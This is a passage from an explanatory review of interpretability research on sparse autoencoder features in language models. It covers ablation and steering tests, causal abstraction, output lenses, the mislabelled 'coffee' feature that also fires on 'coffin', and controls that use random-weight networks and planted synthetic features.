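$$\mathbf{x}'_{\text{base}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} + (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Suppose the "plural nouns" feature has an activation of 3.2 on "The dogs" and 0.1 on "The dog", and never goes above 3.3. The network gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. Suppose also that the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 3.0 after "The dogs" and −2.0 after "The dog", and that each unit of the feature's activation adds 0.5 to this difference. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "are" is 1/(1 + e^(−difference)).

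| Edit | Activation | "are" minus "is" | Chance of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation on "The dogs" | 3.2 → 0 | 3.0 → 1.4 | 95% → 80% |
| Interchange from "The dogs" into "The dog" | 0.1 → 3.2 | −2.0 → −0.45 | 12% → 39% |
| Steering on "The dog" with s = 3 | 0.1 → 10 | −2.0 → 2.95 | 12% → 95% |

Ablation shows that the feature contributes to "are" after "The dogs", but the model still rates "are" as more likely than "is" without it, so something else must also carry the information that the subject is plural. The interchange sets the feature's activation on "The dog" to its level for a plural subject, and the model still rates "is" as more likely. Steering changes the verb, but only at three times the feature's highest natural activation. The feature is one of several influences on the verb, but someone who ran only the steering test could easily conclude that it controls the verb.

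In real networks, adding ten units of a feature needn't affect later layers ten times as much as adding one unit. Ablating a feature that matters can also have no effect if another part of the network supplies the same information. That could be one reason Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features in Pythia-70m that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb.

Ablating an SAE feature takes some care, because the SAE's reconstruction is itself an imperfect copy of the activation vector. Suppose that replacing the vector with its reconstruction lowers the logit of "are" by 0.7, and that leaving one feature out of the reconstruction lowers it by another 0.2. A comparison with the unedited network would blame the feature for all 0.9. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing the reconstruction **x̂**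 with and without the feature:

$$\Delta = \varphi(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - a\,\mathbf{d}) - \varphi(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here φ stands for the rest of the network, which turns the edited vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

Ablation also needs a control, since removing almost anything might damage the model. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a task in which the prompt pairs trigger words with arbitrary labels (for example, "produce" and "smell" go with "find") and the model has to apply the pairing to a new list of words. On examples the model got right, removing nine features that were active on nearly all of them cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. When they removed nine other features with similar activation frequencies and strengths, accuracy averaged 94% over 20 random choices of features.

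The interchange interventions used RAVEL, a test of factual knowledge. The base might be a sentence about which country Paris is in, and the source the same sentence about Tokyo. A successful interchange makes the model answer "Japan" for Paris without changing its answers about Paris's language and continent. An automated search for the smallest set of features that could do this selected between 2,828 and 12,900 entries from dictionaries of about 65,000. Even if the label "country" were right for one of those entries, it would describe a very small part of what determines the answer.

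### Causal abstraction as a strict output link

Most output links predict only the direction in which a given change will push the output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out a much stricter standard in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, maps each variable to a part of the network, and checks that changing the part always has the same effect as changing the variable.

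A suitable algorithm for plural subjects has one variable, N, for the grammatical number of the subject, and outputs "are" if N is plural and "is" if N is singular. The researcher maps N to the "plural nouns" feature and runs interchange interventions on many pairs of sentences. For each pair, the algorithm predicts the verb that fits the subject of the source sentence. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network produces that verb. The feature in the table would have low accuracy, because its natural activation on "The dogs" was not enough to change the verb after "The dog".

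The score needs a baseline. If the two subjects have the same grammatical number in half of the pairs, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a feature with no effect will score 50%. It is better to report a separate score for the pairs on which the verb should change.

The standard becomes stricter as the algorithm gets more variables. If a second variable represents tense, giving "Yesterday the dog" a plural subject must produce "were", so a feature that pushes the model towards "are" in every sentence will fail.

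Single features seldom pass, so researchers often search for a better mapping, in which N corresponds to a combination of many numbers in the activation vector. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this can go badly wrong. They proved that if the mapping can be any function, every network can be mapped onto every algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also built such mappings for untrained language models with random weights, and reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

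The trick is easiest to see in an early layer, before the network has computed anything about grammatical number. If every sentence produces a different activation vector there, a researcher can write the mapping as a lookup table. The table labels the vector for "The dogs near the lamp" as "plural". To represent the same sentence with a singular subject, the researcher can pick any unused vector from which the later layers produce "is". Every interchange will then succeed, but only because the researcher chose the table's entries to give the right outputs.

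One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as most studies have done. This excludes lookup tables, but it is justified only if there is reason to think that networks store their variables linearly. If a network stored number in a curved arrangement, a linear mapping would miss it, and researchers would reject an algorithm that the network follows. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

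Another reply is to test the mapping on sentences not used to build it, since a lookup table has no entries for those. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that questions about which computation a system implements are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This test helps a lot but isn't conclusive, because a flexible enough mapping could learn to recognise plural nouns by itself, from whatever information about the words remains in the layer, and would then succeed on new sentences too.

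The problem is much smaller for ordinary feature labels. The SAE's training fixes a feature's direction before anyone writes the label, and mapping one number to "plural" or "singular" takes only a threshold, which is too simple to hold much of a lookup table. The problem would return if researchers searched thousands of features and kept the one that did best on a small set of sentences, so they should test that feature on new sentences.

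### What a feature adds to the output

To label a feature by the tokens it promotes, researchers must first find those tokens. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which treats the feature's direction as if it were the network's final state and computes a logit for every token from it. This method takes a single matrix multiplication but ignores everything later layers do with the direction.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, tries to include the later layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final state changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. It differs from text to text, so the lens uses an average over a large number of token positions:

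$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{d}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar{J}\,\mathbf{d})$$

J̄ is the average Jacobian for the layer, norm is the network's final rescaling step, and W_U is the table of weights that turns the final state into logits. If a small push along **d** raises the logit of "are" by 0.9 per unit in one text and by 0.3 in another, the average effect across the two texts is 0.6 per unit.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. Their revision, the J++ lens, groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The revised lens was more reliable at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Any single average, however, can hide effects that cancel out. For example, a direction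 that raises "are" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half would seem to have no effect on "are".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to examine what neurons contribute to language models' output. Its main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which covers when it is active, doesn't mention John.

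This neuron's two kinds of input, text about hacking and text about the Bible, belong together only because the same word comes next in both. Someone who saw only the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, because the two topics have nothing obvious in common. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is good evidence that many neurons with confusing inputs have a fairly simple output, though the evidence depends on how well the averaged lens reads that output.

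They also tested whether a neuron's output keeps its meaning between layers by moving outputs to other layers, and found that the meaning stays roughly the same across most of them. Otherwise, the label "adds 'John'" would need a layer number to mean anything. Facts were spread across more neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually took changes to many of them, but the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to that fact.

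Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, directly compared labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs for about 12,000 neurons and SAE features from four models. They produced the output-based labels in two ways. In the first, they gave an explainer model the top and bottom 50 tokens from the logit lens. In the second, they raised the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gave the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

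In their output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature while it continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge reads the label and the three sets of texts and has to pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Labels from inputs better predicted which texts activate a feature, while labels from outputs did better on this line-up, often by large margins. Labels that combined both generally did best on both tests, beating the best single method by 6–10% on Gemma-2. Still, the judge was right about 66% of the time for features of the network's running state, and only 45–50% of the time for features inside the individual layers. The line-up is also fairly easy to pass, since a vague label only has to fit the feature better than it fits two random ones.

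One of their features is active mainly on sentences about competition in business, and its output promotes words about war. Neither description is a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand, choosing only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of the pairs, the labels were similar. In 23%, they described different parts of a larger whole, as with the war feature. In another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and the remaining 13% had no clear relation. So although every label was partly right, the input label was a fairly complete description of the feature in less than half of these cases.

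A feature can also have an output label when no text in the collection activates it, which rules out an input label. Up to 29% of the features in some of the Gemma-2 dictionaries were "dead" in this way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that these features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features of the running state and 9% of those inside the layers. Most of the activated features required only one ordinary token after the marker that begins every text.

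### Which features steer well

Many people want labels so they can find features to steer. To make the model talk about apples, for example, they search the dictionary for "apples" and turn up the matching feature. This often fails, for reasons researchers understand fairly well.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in Gemma-2 two scores. Both use the feature's top 20 tokens in the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they steered the model with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the most favoured token on the list became, with a small correction for its rank.

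A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did not visibly change the story the model was writing, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers, output scores were high in the late layers, and both were low in the middle layers.

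The label "the word 'primary'" is correct for the "primary" feature, which signals to later layers that the current word is "primary". Its effect on the output makes sense because the next word is usually "school". People who expect the feature to make the model *write* "primary" have wrongly assumed that it promotes the word it represents.

Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores, which raised the average number of listed tokens in a generated text from around 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This improvement is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether steering promotes tokens on the list. They also report a two- to threefold improvement on a separate benchmark, AxBench, in which a language model judges the texts. But that figure compares the filtered features with results published by AxBench's creators. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised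 the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, so a good part of the reported gain must have come from other differences in the set-up. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

Choosing features by how strongly they correlate with the desired behaviour doesn't work very well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several tasks and steering methods and found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best ones to steer.

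Labels could still be useful for steering if better labels went with better control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to find out, using three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE got an interpretability score from a detection test, and also a steering score. For the steering score, a judge rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F):

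$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a feature that fills the text with its concept but ruins the grammar gets no credit.

The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, so in a random pair of the SAEs, ignoring ties, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared or reversed among the least sparse, but these figures are rough because there were only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level.

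Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that changed the model's next-token probabilities a lot when amplified. This improved steering by about 53% over Arad and colleagues' output score, and the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to around zero. Their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant to the best steering features, or possibly even harmful, seems too strong. Comparing only each SAE's most effective features could shrink the differences in steering between SAEs, leaving less for interpretability to correlate with. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether accurately labelled features are easier to steer than badly labelled ones in the same dictionary.

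Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared single features. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were both active on the word "green", with similar top texts and similar promoted tokens. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The feature that had no effect on the answer about grass feeds later features about the codes that web pages use for colours, while the one that mattered feeds later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers used this difference to make a prediction, which they tested by asking the model for the web code of green. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. If they had tested that feature only on the question about grass, they would have wrongly concluded that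 it had no effect on what the model says about green.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, where only one in each group affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5. With only the top texts, the score was 0.457. The promoted tokens barely helped (0.446), but a list of the later features that each candidate connects to lowered the score to 0.381, and all three together lowered it to 0.355. The test was small and preliminary, but with the information most labels are based on, Claude did only slightly better than guessing.

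### The coffee feature that activates on coffins

In 2024 Anthropic showed that turning up a feature could make Claude 3 Sonnet bring up a bridge when someone asked the way to the grocery store. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a public dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They would say that a feature matches a human concept only if it is active on instances of the concept (an input link) and changing it changes the concept's role in the output (an output link).

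Their first feature, in layer 18, clearly matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of writing about a margarita. When they turned it down, the model no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes from Brazil. Features for sadness, for "would have" and for lists also behaved as labelled.

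A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" did not change behaviour as its label says. It was active on "coffee" but also on "coffin", and apparently responds to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something into the ground. The unedited model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature turned far down, the model wrote "casket" instead. The feature therefore has a clear and consistent effect that matches its activations, although its label is wrong.

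A similar feature for "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another was labelled as representing exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on a photographer's exposure settings, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. In all three cases, a test restricted to coffee, Morocco or hazards would have confirmed the label.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features about coffee, with labels that mention things such as cafés, wine and cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. Across all layers, they found more than 150 features with labels about coffee. Three of these had the same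 label, "references to coffee", but affected the output differently.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so we can't tell from their study how common coffin features are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a reason for concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. This is a fair warning about unchecked labels but a weaker argument against SAEs, because the layer-29 feature would have been usable with the label "words containing 'coff'".

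### Steering one feature and moving many concepts

An output link normally specifies what should change, but a good one also specifies what should stay the same, and this second requirement is harder to satisfy.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 383,000 sentences from a set of grammar rules. The rules let them control each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and how often these properties occurred together, for instance by making most of the science sentences positive. They trained SAEs on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B, then checked what the features responded to and what effects the features had.

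Most features responded to only one of the four concepts in the input. Each concept was spread over many features, though, and a classifier needed at least ten of them before its gains levelled off. Such selectivity would normally suggest that one can steer the tense of a sentence without changing its sentiment.

Mueller and colleagues chose features to steer by estimating how much each one would affect a classifier's prediction of the concept from the model's last layer. Steering most of these features affected several concepts at once, even when the SAEs were trained on data in which the concepts were unrelated. The features mostly changed separate parts of the network's state, so overlap between them can't explain this result. A feature can change a part of the state that no other feature changes and still affect tense, sentiment and subject area together, because later layers use that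 part for all three.

Counting plural verbs is not enough to test the "plural nouns" feature. If raising the feature turned "The dog is happy" into "The dog were sad", the change would count as a success on the verb test. It would be more useful to link the label to a change in the verb's number with no change in its tense or in the mood of the text.

A feature's effects can also vary from one text to the next. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same feature in up to 64 texts on which it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. They then checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across texts. Only 25 of the 10,632 features that RAVEL had linked to countries, and that were active in enough texts, had one consistent direction. About 19% had effects that stayed within a few directions. The researchers had also made 239 selections of features that were active throughout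 tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, and only three of those had a single direction.

Even a perfect "plural subject" feature could fail this test, so the result does not necessarily show that the labels are wrong. For example, removing the feature might lower "are" by 1 and raise "is" by 1 in a present-tense sentence, but lower "were" by 1 and raise "was" by 1 in a past-tense sentence. With the tokens in the order "are", "is", "were", "was", the two effects are (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Their dot product is 0, so they have no direction in common, although both are exactly what the label predicts. Hoang and colleagues make the same point about features that help the model copy a word, which have to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

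The result counts against labels that consist of a fixed list of promoted tokens, and against the expectation that adding one vector will have the same effect everywhere. However, it comes from one layer of one small model, and most of the features fitted none of the patterns that the researchers tested for. Shone and Dunlap found neurons whose outputs had a stable meaning, but they read that meaning with a lens that averages over texts, which removes the kind of variation that Hoang and colleagues measured. The two results therefore do not necessarily conflict. Running the ablation test on Shone and Dunlap's neurons would show how much of the stability remains.

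Sometimes the effect of an intervention depends on how the model is using the information. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment from Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, in which researchers intervened on Claude's representation of the fact that a passage was in Spanish. Claude's answer to a question that depended on the language changed to "Victor Hugo", a French author. But when Claude was continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The label "Spanish" could plausibly be linked to at least two kinds of output, answers to questions and the language of the text, but the intervention confirmed only the link to answers.

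### Unnatural strengths and rival labels

Steering usually pushes a feature's activation outside the range found in ordinary text, and researchers measure the push in different units. Wang and colleagues use multiples of the feature's own highest activation. Arad and colleagues use multiples of the activation of the prompt's most active feature. In the coffee study, the unit is the feature's current activation, so a coefficient of −1 ablates the feature. The coefficient of −20 that removed the coffin would change an activation of 1 to −19. The SAE cannot produce negative activations, so the experiment put the model in a state that the feature never causes by itself.

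Whether a label passes can depend on the steering strength. Ronge and colleagues steered a tennis feature on the prompt "My favorite sport is", which the model normally completed with baseball. At a strength of 1, the model switched to soccer and also mentioned basketball, but not tennis. At 2, it wrote about tennis. Fixing the strength in advance is safer, as with the threshold in an activation link.

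Keeping the steering strength low is only a partial solution. In a 2024 test, Anthropic found that steering 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 did not significantly lower the model's score on a general knowledge exam. Ronge and colleagues object that features with little effect on anything would also pass this test. Interchange interventions are safer because they give the feature a value it really has on some text, but the resulting combination of features can still be unnatural. If someone copies the plural feature's value from "The dogs" into "The dog", every other feature still marks the subject as singular, and the network may never have been in such a mixed state during training.

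Even a clean effect at a natural strength usually fits several labels. If raising a feature makes "are" more likely after "The dog", its label could be "plural subject" or just "the word 'are'". Both labels fit equally well until someone tries a sentence such as "Yesterday the dog", where raising the feature should make "were" more likely under the first label and "are" more likely under the second. The funeral sentence has the same weakness. Writing "casket" for "coffin" rules out "references to coffee", but it fits both "words containing 'coff'" and a feature for only the words "coffee" and "coffin". A sentence about a king's empty treasury, where the natural next word is "coffers", would distinguish these two labels.

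## Tests on networks and data where the right answer is known

A detection score of 88% is hard to judge without knowing what a meaningless feature would score. Researchers can find out by running the same procedure on a control, something they know lacks whatever the label describes. They can also build artificial data from features they choose, then count how many of those features an SAE finds.

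### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 unrelated signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect about 50 false alarms.

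Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems and propose a test. Researchers choose a measure of success, T, and compute it for the trained network and for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none does as well as the trained network. If six do, it is 7/21 (about 0.33), and the result could easily be due to something other than training.

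They tried this on BERT with film reviews. Classifiers that read the activations of any one layer could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer was significantly better than 100 random copies of BERT, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still carry the information, because even a random network receives the words of the review, and a classifier can use whatever traces they leave. So some of the accuracy in Joshi and colleagues' BERT example probably doesn't depend on BERT's training.

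### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on feature labels. They took Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
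- the model with random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones, with or without its trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the network's input);
- a control that received a new random vector for every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each dictionary and then served as the judge in a fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The paper prints two randomly chosen features from each of eight layers, and their scores average about 0.85 for both the trained model and the version with random weights and trained embeddings. The trained and random versions differed more clearly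 in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer network.

One feature of the random network is active on the word "record" and has a matching label that scores 0.97. Another is active on "hand". Its label is about body parts and things people hold, and scores 0.92, although three of the feature's five printed examples contain "on the other hand". A third is active on the fragment "unted", as in "haunted" and "headhunted", but its label is about the fragment "ol" and still scores 0.93. It is unclear how the judge did so well with a label that doesn't fit. A clue in every test item, such as the marked ninth token that Chen found on Neuronpedia, would probably have raised the control's scores too.

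Labels like "record" are right, though, and this is the main reply to the result. A random network does the same computation every time it receives the same text, so a word can leave a recognisable trace in its activations. Heap and colleagues show how this works for a layer that only multiplies its input by a fixed table of random weights, W. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, the output is

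$$W\mathbf{x} = W\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i f_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The activations fᵢ are the same as before and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can find the same sparse structure in the output. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, and in small experiments, random networks with such a step produced sparse-looking outputs even from inputs without sparse structure. Random layers may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

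The reply works for input links, since "record" is a good input label for a feature of a random network. The result is a reason not to infer from a high average score that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim no more than that, and they also found a difference between the trained and random models that doesn't show up in the average. They measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, where 0 means that a single token gets all of it. In the printed examples from layer 16 onwards, this measure averages about 0.5 for the trained model and is mostly around 0.1 or less for the random one. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned a concept should therefore look for features that respond to many different words and still have accurate labels.

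### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the SAE instead. It compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, each direction can change, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only the directions and the signal strength needed to activate each feature.

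The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. Single-feature accuracy is how well the best entry sorts texts by a property such as language or profession, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the test in which an edit should change Paris's country to Tokyo's without changing its language.

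| | Fully trained | Nearly random directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Single-feature accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fourth measure was a detection test on automatic labels. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with nearly random directions scored 0.88. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

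The fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 for editing, so the study's summary that the two match is too strong. But many of the differences are small. Random directions scored 0.69 against 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs, so a score of 0.72 doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

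A detection test measures only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with random or nearly random decoder directions still has a fully trained encoder, so it is not surprising that its labels score well. A random encoder is the better control for an input label, and scores fell a lot with that control. Still, 30% is a large share for features with untrained encoder weights, so a single label with a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that training found anything.

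A "nearly random" direction can also contain more learning than the phrase suggests. If its cosine with its starting value is 0.8, it can have a random component of 0.8 and a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature the model uses, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper correctly calculates that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any entry is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but an entry could be useful without being that close to a feature. However, raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 limits the learned component to 0.31, and the editing score still only fell to 0.68.

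The editing test may be too easy. Hoang and colleagues found that a successful edit can involve thousands of dictionary entries, and one can build almost any change from that many random directions. Similarly, the single-feature test picks the best of 73,728 entries, some of which will match a property by luck.

### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can count how many an SAE has missed. The same study therefore generated artificial activation vectors in 100 dimensions, with about 20 of 3,200 random directions active in each vector. It gave the SAEs the correct total number of entries and the correct number to activate for each vector.

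When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had entries with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

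An SAE can reconstruct well and still miss most features, partly because common features account for most of what there is to reconstruct. In the second version, the features' frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². The most common 8% therefore supply 1 − 10^(−4.3 × 0.08), or about 55%, of all the activity, so an SAE can reconstruct more than half of it by learning only those features.

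The other reason is that a large dictionary can approximate almost any vector, whether or not its entries are true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. After 20 such steps, only about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, is left. A dictionary with no true features could therefore explain more than 90% of the variance using 20 entries per vector. Most SAEs choose all their entries in one step, which works less well, but 67% is not impressive by comparison.

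Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested several types of SAE and found none that was perfect. One type, Matching Pursuit, chooses its entries one at a time, and it used the overlap between directions to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features. Their benchmark is larger and more realistic, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". For this benchmark they recommend SAEs with only 4,096 entries, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

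### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark is a minimum requirement. SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, and the artificial data is built that way, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable as long as the artificial data is not harder in some other way. Nobody knows how many features real models have, and if those features overlap less than 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions do, an SAE could fail on the artificial data and still work on the model.

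Some direct evidence suggests that the results carry over to real models. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few entries must reconstruct the input by themselves, recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests and also do well on standard tests with real models, despite poor reconstruction in both settings. Matching Pursuit shows the opposite pattern, with good reconstruction but poor test results in both settings.

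Individual recovery rates probably don't carry over, because they depend heavily on how the SAE is trained. On the same data, changing the rule for choosing active entries raised recovery from almost nothing to 99.9%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a run on SynthSAEBench in which Matryoshka came last. The average cosine between a true feature and the nearest entry was at most 0.38 for Matryoshka and as high as 0.83 for TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong. The claim that "SAEs find 7–9% of features" covers only three training methods on one artificial dataset, and a better method could make it out of date.

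TopK's success might be one such improvement. The study calls it an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with random parts were still competitive with fully trained ones on Gemma. But the study's main conclusion is that the tests it used on Gemma cannot establish that an SAE has recovered features well, so a near tie on those tests cannot show that TopK recovered them badly.

Researchers can also use planted features to check the tests themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared scores from a standard set of SAE tests with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. The comparison included scrambled dictionaries and a perfect one. At some settings, one test gave better dictionaries lower scores. On Gemma, that test and another also gave SAEs lower scores as training went on.

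Chanin could not check automated labelling this way, because planted features are random directions with no words attached. All of these results therefore show only whether an SAE has found the right directions. A label can describe an entry's activations accurately even if the entry matches no true feature well. Mueller and colleagues' generated sentences have the opposite limitation, because their tense and sentiment are known but the features of the language model that processes them are not. Chanin repeated the labelling test five times on one real dictionary and estimated that differences below about 0.016 between single runs are unreliable. The gap between 0.90 for ordinary directions and 0.88 for nearly random ones is only slightly larger.

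### Controls for the plural links

Suppose that in 90% of the test sentences, a feature is active (above its threshold) if and only if the model prefers a plural verb. If half the sentences get plural verbs and the feature is active on half, an unrelated feature would agree with the verb 50% of the time, so 90% is strong evidence that the two are related. But if 90% of the sentences get plural verbs and the feature is active on 90%, an unrelated feature would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so chance would produce most of the agreement. A researcher can estimate this chance level in seconds by shuffling the activations among the sentences.

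Another control is a network with random weights, which shows whether the agreement depends on training. Such a network could easily have a feature for "dogs". A feature that covers "dogs", "mice" and "children" but stays inactive on their singular forms would be much more surprising, unless the network keeps trained embeddings that already mark plurals. There should also be no link between the feature and "are", since the network never learned to put "are" after a plural subject. For a steering test, the natural control is to push the model equally far in a random direction. If this makes "are" just as likely, the effect doesn't depend on the feature.

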